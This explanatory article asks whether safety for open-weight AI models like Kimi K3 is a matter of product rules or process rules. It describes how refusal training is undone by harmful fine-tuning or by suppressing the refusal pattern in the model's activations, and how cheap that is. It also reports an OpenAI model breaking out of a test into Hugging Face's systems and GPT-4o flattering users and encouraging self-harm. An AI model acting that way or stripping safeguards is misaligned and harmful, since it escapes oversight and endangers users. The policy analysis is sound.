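# Open-weight AI models: is safety a property of the released file or a duty on its developer?

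## Model weights, open release, and the difference between product rules and process rules

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights that anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who has them can run and change the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it back. Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, all from Chinese companies, are among the best-known open-weight families at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the answers.

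A government that wants AI models to be safe can regulate the models themselves or their developers' conduct. Lawyers call a requirement on the good a product rule and a requirement on the maker's conduct a process rule. Food law's limit on pesticide residue on fruit is a product rule, because it applies however the farmer grew the fruit. Mining law uses a process rule when it requires a company to restore the land it dug up, regardless of the ore it extracted. Open-weight models don't fit this division well, so regulators must ask whether safety is a property of the released file or a duty on the developer who released it.

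### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The layout of the calculation is the model's architecture, which an engineer can describe in a few pages. The weights are the numbers that fill the layout, and there are a great many of them.

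Nobody types the weights in. Training starts from random numbers and has the model predict the next token of some real text. A formula called the loss scores each prediction. The usual one is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6; at 0.5 the loss is about 0.7. The training software then works out, for every weight $w$, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

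$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Developers call this first long stage pretraining. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. A person can learn almost nothing about what the model knows or will do by reading the weights, so the usual way to find out is to run it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but costs far less because it starts from finished weights. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. In a related method, reinforcement learning, software scores the model's own attempts at a task and adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes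 the Chinese company's latest model, K3.1 Pro, as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

K3's weights were already public by then, so anyone with enough computing power could have started from the same model. Fine-tuning requires the weights, but not the original training data or the developer's consent.

The need for enough computing power does limit who can run an open-weight model. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) pointed out when the file was released that a consumer graphics card cannot run it. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. The large ones can be run by anyone who can rent a cluster of suitable machines,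 including many companies and universities and some criminals.

### Hosted, open-weight and open-source

With a hosted model, users send text to a service and get text back, while the operator keeps the weights. A model can be both hosted and open-weight. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October 2026 and published the weights on November 4. Many people also use open-weight models through a third party's service. For them the model is hosted in practice, but anyone unhappy with that service's restrictions can download the weights.

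Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". In software, that phrase means that the programmers publish the source code, the human-readable text from which anyone can rebuild and alter the program, under a licence that permits it. The nearest equivalent for a model would be the training data and the code that ran the training. Hall (2026) notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that developers of open-weight models usually publish neither. An outsider can therefore modify the model freely but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Some developers also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, which may matter in court but does not physically limit what the holder of the file can do.

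The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gives several reasons to want the file in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider will alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights. Hall gives an example from summer 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

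### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights. The most common is trained refusal, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. The refusal behavior is then stored in the same weights as everything else the model does. Another is to leave certain material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and can reveal little about it even when it doesn't refuse.

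Other safeguards are separate from the weights and run on the operator's computers. A filter (often a small separate model) can screen each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. Staff can monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, check who a customer is before granting access to riskier abilities, and ban people.

This division follows *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. They found many official definitions of "AI system" but few of "AI model", so the boundary between the two is often vague. That boundary can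 determine who is criminally liable, as in a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, where a court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had added around it had elicited the behaviour.

A test from July 2026 shows that an operator can switch off a model's system-level safeguards without changing its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3 with that of leading American hosted models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models ran with these safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have them on.

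When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards trained into them are released too. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on control over access, which the developer loses on release. The developer also cannot withdraw the model or repair flaws in copies that people already hold. Trained refusal remains in the weights, but a holder can often remove it by further training, and it may be weak even before that. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the offensive tasks that the British and American testers set.

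Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies outside the weights, in the software that lets a model run code and open files. But anyone can build that software around an open-weight model, and the original developer can't control how they do it.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable as of September. In August, according to Hall, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of a year's downloads from its site to Chinese models, more than to American ones. The main American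 open-weight models are Meta's Llama, which was the most downloaded family for years until Qwen passed it in February 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1.

The lag between open-weight models and the best hosted ones matters for safety because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before a new ability becomes available without controls. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber capability. Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a software flaw, and also had it attack simulated networks. The main network represents a company with about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, perhaps 20 hours' work for a human expert. The testers then found the hosted model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026,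 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, a gap of four months. On the main simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The estimate has weaknesses, most of which AISI points out. The figure from the simulated networks is based on only a few networks. The testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. A bigger problem is that the hosted models in the comparison all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The estimate of four to seven months is therefore for how long open models took to reach last winter's level, and nobody could know in July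 how long they would take to match the April models.

In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate test of writing working exploits for flaws in a web browser's engine, K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3 was therefore well behind the strongest models in the summer. Still, it completed the whole network attack, which had no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could break into small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

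Measures of general ability give similar lags. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader, was at a level that a public hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The figure for Amazon's Ergo was 177 days. All these numbers compare public releases, and the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models.

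### Product rules, process rules and the inspector

The distinction between product rules and process rules comes from disputes over trade and pollution. A product rule concerns what a good must be or do when it reaches the user, while a process rule concerns how someone makes the good or how the maker must behave. In *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993), the American law professor Richard Stewart gave limits on pesticide residues in food and taxes on the lead content of fuel as examples of product measures. His examples of process measures were limits on what a factory discharges into a river and laws on restoring mined land. Stewart expected governments to harmonise product rules more easily than process rules. Scharpf (2001) used the same distinction in *What Have We Learned?* to work out where national policies can withstand economic integration.

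Some production rules exist only because the production method affects the finished good. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls these rules product-related. In its standard example, an importing country requires exporters to heat timber or treat it with chemicals, because untreated wood can carry pests into the importer's forests. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) classes a rule as non-product-related if the method it covers does its damage at the place of production and leaves the good unchanged.

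The difference between product rules and process rules helps determine what the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers. The agreement limits how WTO members may use technical requirements against imports. It defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". On the OECD's reading, the words "their related" mean that a rule on a production method is covered only if the method affects the product's characteristics, so the agreement covers heat treatment of timber but not a limit on a sawmill's smoke. The agreement also requires governments to write their requirements, wherever appropriate, in terms of a product's performance rather than its design, and it does not cover services.

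A practical test for sorting actual rules is whether an inspector could tell if the maker complied by examining only the finished good. The inspector may use any laboratory equipment but cannot visit the factory, read the records or question the staff.

American law limits lead in household paint to 90 parts per million. This is a product rule because an inspector can check compliance by drying a sample and measuring the lead, without knowing how the factory mixes the paint.

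Pasteurised milk is a little different because the rule prescribes a step: the dairy must heat the milk to a certain temperature for a certain time. This heating changes the milk in a way that a laboratory can detect. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that survives slightly more heat than the disease-causing bacteria do. If the enzyme is still active, either the heating fell short or raw milk got in later. A requirement to pasteurise is a product-related process rule, and a laboratory can check compliance by testing a bottle from a shop.

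An inspector cannot tell from a can of tuna whether it is dolphin-safe. Some fishing fleets catch tuna by setting nets around dolphins, which then drown, but the fish in the can is the same either way. Only someone who was on the boat, or who trusts its paperwork, can vouch for how the tuna was caught. The United States once banned tuna from Mexican boats that did not meet its limits on dolphin deaths. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner, found the ban inconsistent with trade rules. Member governments never formally adopted the ruling, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether process rules, which govern how a product is made, are suspect in trade law. Howse and Regan treat the supposed ban on process rules as conventional wisdom with a weak basis, and Charnovitz (2002), in *The Law of Environmental 'PPMs' in the WTO*, concludes that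 WTO law does not prohibit them. The dispute is about what governments may do at the border, and both sides agree that examining the tuna cannot show whether dolphins were harmed.

The inspector's test differs slightly from the legal definition. The OECD asks whether a method changes the product, while the test is whether anyone could find that out by examining the product. The two usually agree, and Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) defines non-product-related methods as those that leave no physical trace. But the OECD concedes that some real characteristics of a product are hard to inspect or need highly sophisticated testing, in which case the good comes with a certificate of how it was made, usually from the exporting country. Better laboratory methods can therefore make a certificate unnecessary, which matters a good deal for AI because its methods are still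 new.

### The test on a hosted model

A hosted model is more like a service than a good, so the trade agreement's terms apply to it only by analogy. The analogy works fairly well if "holding the finished good" means having an ordinary customer account.

A rule might require a model to refuse to help build a weapon. To check this, the inspector sends it a few hundred such requests and counts the refusals. This is a product rule, much like the one on paint, except that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the rule has to specify how many attempts the inspector gets. The inspector also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter in front of them. For a hosted model that hardly matters, because every user gets the same combination. The result becomes out of date whenever the operator changes the system, but the operator can also fix a failure for all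 users at once.

By contrast, a rule that the developer must protect the weights against theft is a process rule, like the one for tuna. Copying the file doesn't change the model's answers, so an inspector can't check compliance by testing the model. The inspector has to go to the company and look at who can log in to which machines.

A process rule can also require the developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before its own staff start using it. AI companies use new models for their own coding and research, sometimes well before any public release. A model that passed careful tests has the same weights as it would if nobody had tested it, and some models are never offered to customers, so there is no finished product to inspect. An inspector has to look for evidence of testing in the company's records.

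Rules for hosted models are fairly easy to classify. Rules on behaviour are product rules, rules on security and testing are process rules, and a single company is responsible for both.

Open release upsets this, even though the inspector can now examine the weights themselves. The filters and monitoring are gone, and any refusals the inspector counts are those of the file as published, which anyone who downloads it can alter within hours. A rule that the model must refuse could mean that the published file refuses, which anyone can check but which may protect nobody. It could also mean that the model must keep refusing after strangers have tried to alter it, in which case the inspector has to decide how hard the strangers try. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a production step, like pasteurisation, but its only trace in the file is knowledge the model lacks, and the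 training data that would confirm the step is usually unpublished. Testing before release leaves no trace in the file, yet it is the developer's last chance to act on what the tests find.

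## How publication makes one file both the product and the means of production

Customers of a hosted model buy answers, while the operator keeps the weights that produce them. Buying more answers does not give a customer the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone who downloads them the means of producing answers themselves.

The public copy of the file is identical to the copy on the developer's servers. Release changes only who can hold the file, and that determines which safety measures still work and which rules still have a purpose.

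### Weights as factory equipment

AI companies guard their weights because the file holds the result of nearly everything they spent on the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the costs of training and running models. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model.

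RAND interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand most operations by leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 should withstand most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. RAND thought nobody could reach Level 5 in 2024. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were just finishing Level 2.

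From Level 3 up, staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. At one megabyte per second, stealing them would take about 18 days, while the text of an ordinary answer would get through in a moment. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very useful, and others thought they would do little to prevent theft and would hinder legitimate work.

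Companies write similar measures into their safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. Under the plans it listed there in October 2024, staff would have to give a reason and get approval for temporary access to the weights, and the company would use fake weights as bait for intruders.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists nine safety practices for developers, including securing model weights and testing models for dangerous abilities. These practices are all process rules.

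Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rule against stealing them has nothing left to protect. RAND excluded published models from its study because securing one copy has no value when anyone can download another. But the rule matters until release. If a thief gets the weights during testing, the developer may no longer be able to decide whether the public gets the model.

After release, users have a different security problem, which is knowing whether their copy is genuine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, and that any participant could add hidden harmful behaviour. A developer can help by publishing a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight.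 Anyone can then check a download against it without visiting the developer. A product rule could therefore cover authenticity, though secrecy is a matter for process rules.

### From finished model to raw material

Some companies simply use open-weight models, while others build on them. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Moonshot similarly trained K3.1 Pro from K3.

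Fine-tuning is only one way to make a new model from an old one. Merging combines models that have the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, by storing each weight less precisely or removing weights that matter little. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about half a byte each, so the model was already heavily compressed when it was released. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's answers.

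A company can distill a hosted model without its weights by buying the model's answers and training on them. Gordon reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing so illicitly. A hosted model's answers can therefore be a means of production, so operators try to prohibit this use. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), customers of the hosted service may not use it to develop competing models without permission. Moonshot AI's licence for the K3 weights has no such ban.

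Having the weights also makes distillation easier. The distiller can generate as many answers as its computers allow and see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. No operator can cut off its access. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own open-weight model, Inkling.

Many ordinary goods are both products and inputs. Households buy flour as a product, while bakeries buy it as an input. But a bakery uses the flour up and can't turn the bread back into flour. Someone who fine-tunes a model still has the original weights, along with a new set that other people can copy and modify again.

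### Kimi K3 before and after July 27

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, through its website, apps and programming interface. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by July 27. Until then, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's service.

TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported on July 20 that Moonshot had run short of computing power and stopped accepting new consumer subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones. Moonshot could have shut off access just as quickly if it had discovered a dangerous flaw.

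On July 27 Moonshot posted K3's weights on Hugging Face. Willison found seven companies already selling access to the model on OpenRouter that day, most at Moonshot's own prices. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had explained shortly before, in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that a company short of chips can spread its model using computers that other companies paid for. Publication thus relieved Moonshot's capacity problem but also ended its control over access.

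| What Moonshot can do | July 16 to 26, hosted only | From July 27, on its own service | From July 27, on other people's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | Yes | Yes | No, unless the holder shares them |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the holder installs a filter |
| Repair a flaw | For all users at once | For its own customers | It can publish a new version, which holders may ignore |
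| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Moonshot still has considerable power over its own service. The Moonshot AI terms, which the company updated the day after it published the weights, allow it to block content, close accounts and stop serving customers who break its rules. It also labels the service's output as AI-generated, visibly and in the hidden data attached to files.

Moonshot AI can control how K3 is used on other people's machines only through the licence. The licence lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, subject to some commercial conditions. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence requires holders to obey the law, but it does not list forbidden uses or allow Moonshot to recall the model.

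Stricter terms might not have helped much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. The commercial conditions on K3 are probably easier to enforce than a ban on private misuse, because a large company selling access to the model has to advertise.

K3 also had a known fault at launch. Moonshot AI warned that the model could be too proactive, making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it met a small problem or an unclear request, and advised users to give it stricter written instructions. Moonshot can retrain the model and replace it for everyone on its own service, but it can't replace downloaded copies. K3.1 Pro has been available since November, but anyone who prefers K3 can keep using the faulty version indefinitely.

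In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two releases. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting sites to take down the old one. That would have made the faulty version harder to find, but would not have changed the copies people already had.

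### What the developer gives up and what users get

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses the ability to respond to new attacks, as well as its control over filters, monitoring and user accounts. Anthropic's 2024 plans included quickly retraining its filters whenever somebody found a new way past them. This works only if requests go through computers that Anthropic or a cooperating host controls. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but anyone running the model can easily switch the filters off.

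The developer also loses information. The operator of a hosted model can see what people use it for, including how often they try to misuse it, but the developer of an open-weight model can see download counts, which reveal very little about use. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to study the risks of open models or weigh them against the benefits. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, since much of the good people do with open models also goes unrecorded.

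Users can adapt the model and keep a stable version, and they also gain privacy. Moonshot may use its hosted customers' requests and the answers to improve its models unless they contact it to object, whereas people who run K3 themselves needn't share anything. They also don't need an operator's permission, which is why an open-weight model was useful to Hugging Face after an OpenAI model broke in. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and investigators used GLM-5.2 to decrypt material that the intruding agent had left on public services.

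Researchers can measure what happens inside an open-weight model and test changes to it without asking permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time.

This kind of inspection has limits. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users might not know what is in an open-weight model, or whether it sends their data back to its developer. A file of numbers can't send data by itself, but the software that loads and runs it can. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's page for K3 allow code supplied with the model to run on the user's machine. Although no one can read the weights, a careful user can read that code.

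### Recipes, seeds, lathes and source code

Published weights are like a published recipe in that anyone can copy and change them, and the author can't take them back. But a cook can read a recipe and see that it contains peanuts, and still has to make the dish, whereas weights can't be read this way and are already the finished product. The architecture and training method are closer to a recipe. RAND notes, in discussing theft, that an engineer could memorize the architecture but not terabytes of weights. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot also published part of K3's recipe, as a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software. Someone who had those but not the weights would still have to pay to train the model.

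Saved seed is a better comparison for the double role, because a farmer can sell grain as food or plant it to grow more. Seed companies restrict replanting with patents and contracts, much as AI developers restrict use with licences. The seed companies have some chance of enforcing these restrictions, because crops spend a season in open fields where an inspector can take samples. But someone who holds a model can copy it perfectly in hours on a private machine. They can also change the model's behaviour on purpose, while a farmer has little control over what grows from the seed.

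A factory can use a lathe to make things the lathe's manufacturer never approved, including parts for other lathes. The owner can also unscrew the lathe's safety guard, much as someone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards in them. But models spread differently from lathes. Every lathe costs money to build and ship, customs officers can count lathes at the border, and the manufacturer can write to its customers about a dangerous fault. Moonshot had to upload K3 only once, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

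Published source code spreads in almost the same way as weights. A programmer who finds a security flaw can publish a repair, but can't make anyone install it. Code and weights differ, however, in how they can be repaired. A programmer can find the faulty line of code, change it and understand why the change works, whereas nobody can look through K3's 2.8 trillion weights for the part that makes it too proactive. Fine-tuning might suppress the behaviour, but whoever did it would have to run the model many times to find out whether it had worked and what else had changed.

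### Hard cases

A few cases strain the definition of an open-weight model.

Whether a model is open-weight depends on who has access to its file, so an inspector can't establish it by examining the file. Suppose a thief had copied K3 from Moonshot's servers on July 26. The stolen file would have been identical to the one Moonshot published the next day, but K3 would not yet have been an open-weight model, because only Moonshot and the thief would have had it.

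If the thief had posted the file for everyone, K3 would have become an open-weight model without Moonshot's consent. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. A leaked model can reasonably be called open-weight, because people can do the same things with it as with a deliberately published one. Lawmakers may still want to distinguish between a developer that chose to publish and one that failed to prevent a theft.

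A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can set its own conditions. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models under its own terms and forbids customers to use them to build competing products. Its customers therefore have less freedom than someone who downloads K3. The host can monitor and filter its own customers' use, as Moonshot could for everyone before July 27, but Moonshot has no say in this beyond what the host has agreed to by contract.

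Some operators let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the operator trains and runs a modified version, and the customer receives only its answers. Customers can tamper with a model this way even though it isn't open-weight, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have done so through such services. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the operator can reject the training data, test the modified version before switching it on, and delete it if something goes wrong.

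A developer could also split a model between the user and a server. For example, a phone could run the first part of the calculation and send the intermediate numbers to a server, which does the rest. The user has some of the weights and can change them, but can't get an answer without the server, so the operator can still cut off access. How long the operator keeps that control depends on what the server holds. If it holds only a small part of the model, somebody may be able to train a replacement cheaply, which makes the model close to open-weight.

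The reverse can happen when an operator installs the complete weights on a customer's machines under contract. RAND treats this as one of the settings where a company has to protect its weights from copying. The operator can rely on the contract, or on hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the processor is using them. RAND's experts strongly favoured such hardware but thought it was not yet ready in mid-2024. If it works as intended, the customer has the whole file and can run it but can't copy or change it, and the model remains closed.

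## How later changes to the weights remove safeguards, and how this is measured

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the developer's refusal training. This is one form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity after release so that a safeguard stops working. Researchers showed in 2023 that refusal training could be undone for little money. They have since tried to measure how much effort it takes and how dangerous the altered model can become.

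### Why refusal training is fragile

Refusal training uses far fewer examples than pretraining. It changes whether the model complies with requests for help with a weapon, but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights.

In an experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, a set of long questions about creating biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general science questions held up. After further training in biology and web browsing, the copy scored above the approximate level of human experts on the questions the original had refused. The researchers attribute most of the improvement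 in biology to the lost refusals and the browsing.

The arithmetic of training helps explain why a little of it is enough. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and with a helpful answer 1% of the time. Before the software works out these probabilities, the model gives every possible token a raw score $z$. If someone trains the model on a reply that starts helpfully, the loss on the first token is $L = -\ln p$, as in pretraining, and its slope with respect to that token's score is

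$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

When $p = 0.01$, the slope is −0.99, nearly its steepest, so each example has a strong effect. When $p$ reaches 0.9, the effect is only about a tenth as strong, but by then the model usually answers. The rest of the reply needs much less change, because a model that knows the subject already gives the right words high probabilities once it starts answering. Refusals on different subjects also seem to rely on many of the same mechanisms in the weights, so a few examples can remove refusals on subjects that the examples never mention.

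A developer who wants a sturdier safeguard can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing it, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Kinds of tampering and what they cost

The best-studied kind of tampering is harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the refusals from a commercial hosted model with ten such examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning. The same month, Simon Lermen and two colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to about 1%, using one graphics card and less than $200. Both models are now obsolete, but tests on newer ones have had similar results.

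Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A company might train a model on medical records or customer emails, with no harmful examples, and find that it refuses less. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored how fully models help with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after harmful fine-tuning. One likely reason harmless data has this effect is that it consists of requests followed by helpful answers, which pushes the model slightly in the same direction as harmful data. Many downstream modifiers may therefore be weakening safeguards without knowing it, and they have no reason to check unless told to.

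Other methods act on the intermediate numbers a model produces on the way to an answer. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern in these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses. Suppressing the pattern makes the model rarely refuse and requires no harmful training examples. People who share such models call them "abliterated". The edit can also damage other behaviour, and it gets harder as models get larger, though researchers have done it on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

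Merging, compression and distillation can also impair safeguards, though most people use them for ordinary engineering reasons. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet studied these methods as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering. Nearly all the published evidence on tamper resistance is about fine-tuning.

### Several hundred steps

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. Each step makes small adjustments to the weights based on a handful of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo both ordinary safety training and "unlearning" (an attempt to make a finished model forget a subject) within dozens of steps.

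Some developers of defences report much better results, with models that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. A few hundred steps can easily use a few thousand examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. It is still large, because developers test a defence against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders keep looking for one that works.

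The number of training steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that makes an attack ten times longer might delay the attacker by an afternoon. Collecting good training data may be a bigger obstacle, particularly in a field like virology, where a novice can't tell good data from bad, but nobody knows how much it slows attackers down.

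Few developers publish anything about how later changes to the weights affect a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most model downloads as of October 2025 and read the technical report for each one's most popular model family released that year. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering. The other organisations may have run such tests without reporting them, and the survey predates the Chinese releases of 2026.

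### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as it can. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models, as released, refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how capable the model could become if a determined attacker modified it.

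OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI then acted as this attacker, using the same reinforcement learning software it uses for its own products.

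The testers made one version of the model for biology and one for hacking, and removed the refusals from both. They trained the biology version to search the web while working on problems. They also trained it on public and internal biology data, and on published laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For the hacking version, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text.

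Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its hosted model o3 to be below High, so the testers used o3 as the baseline for gpt-oss. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download.

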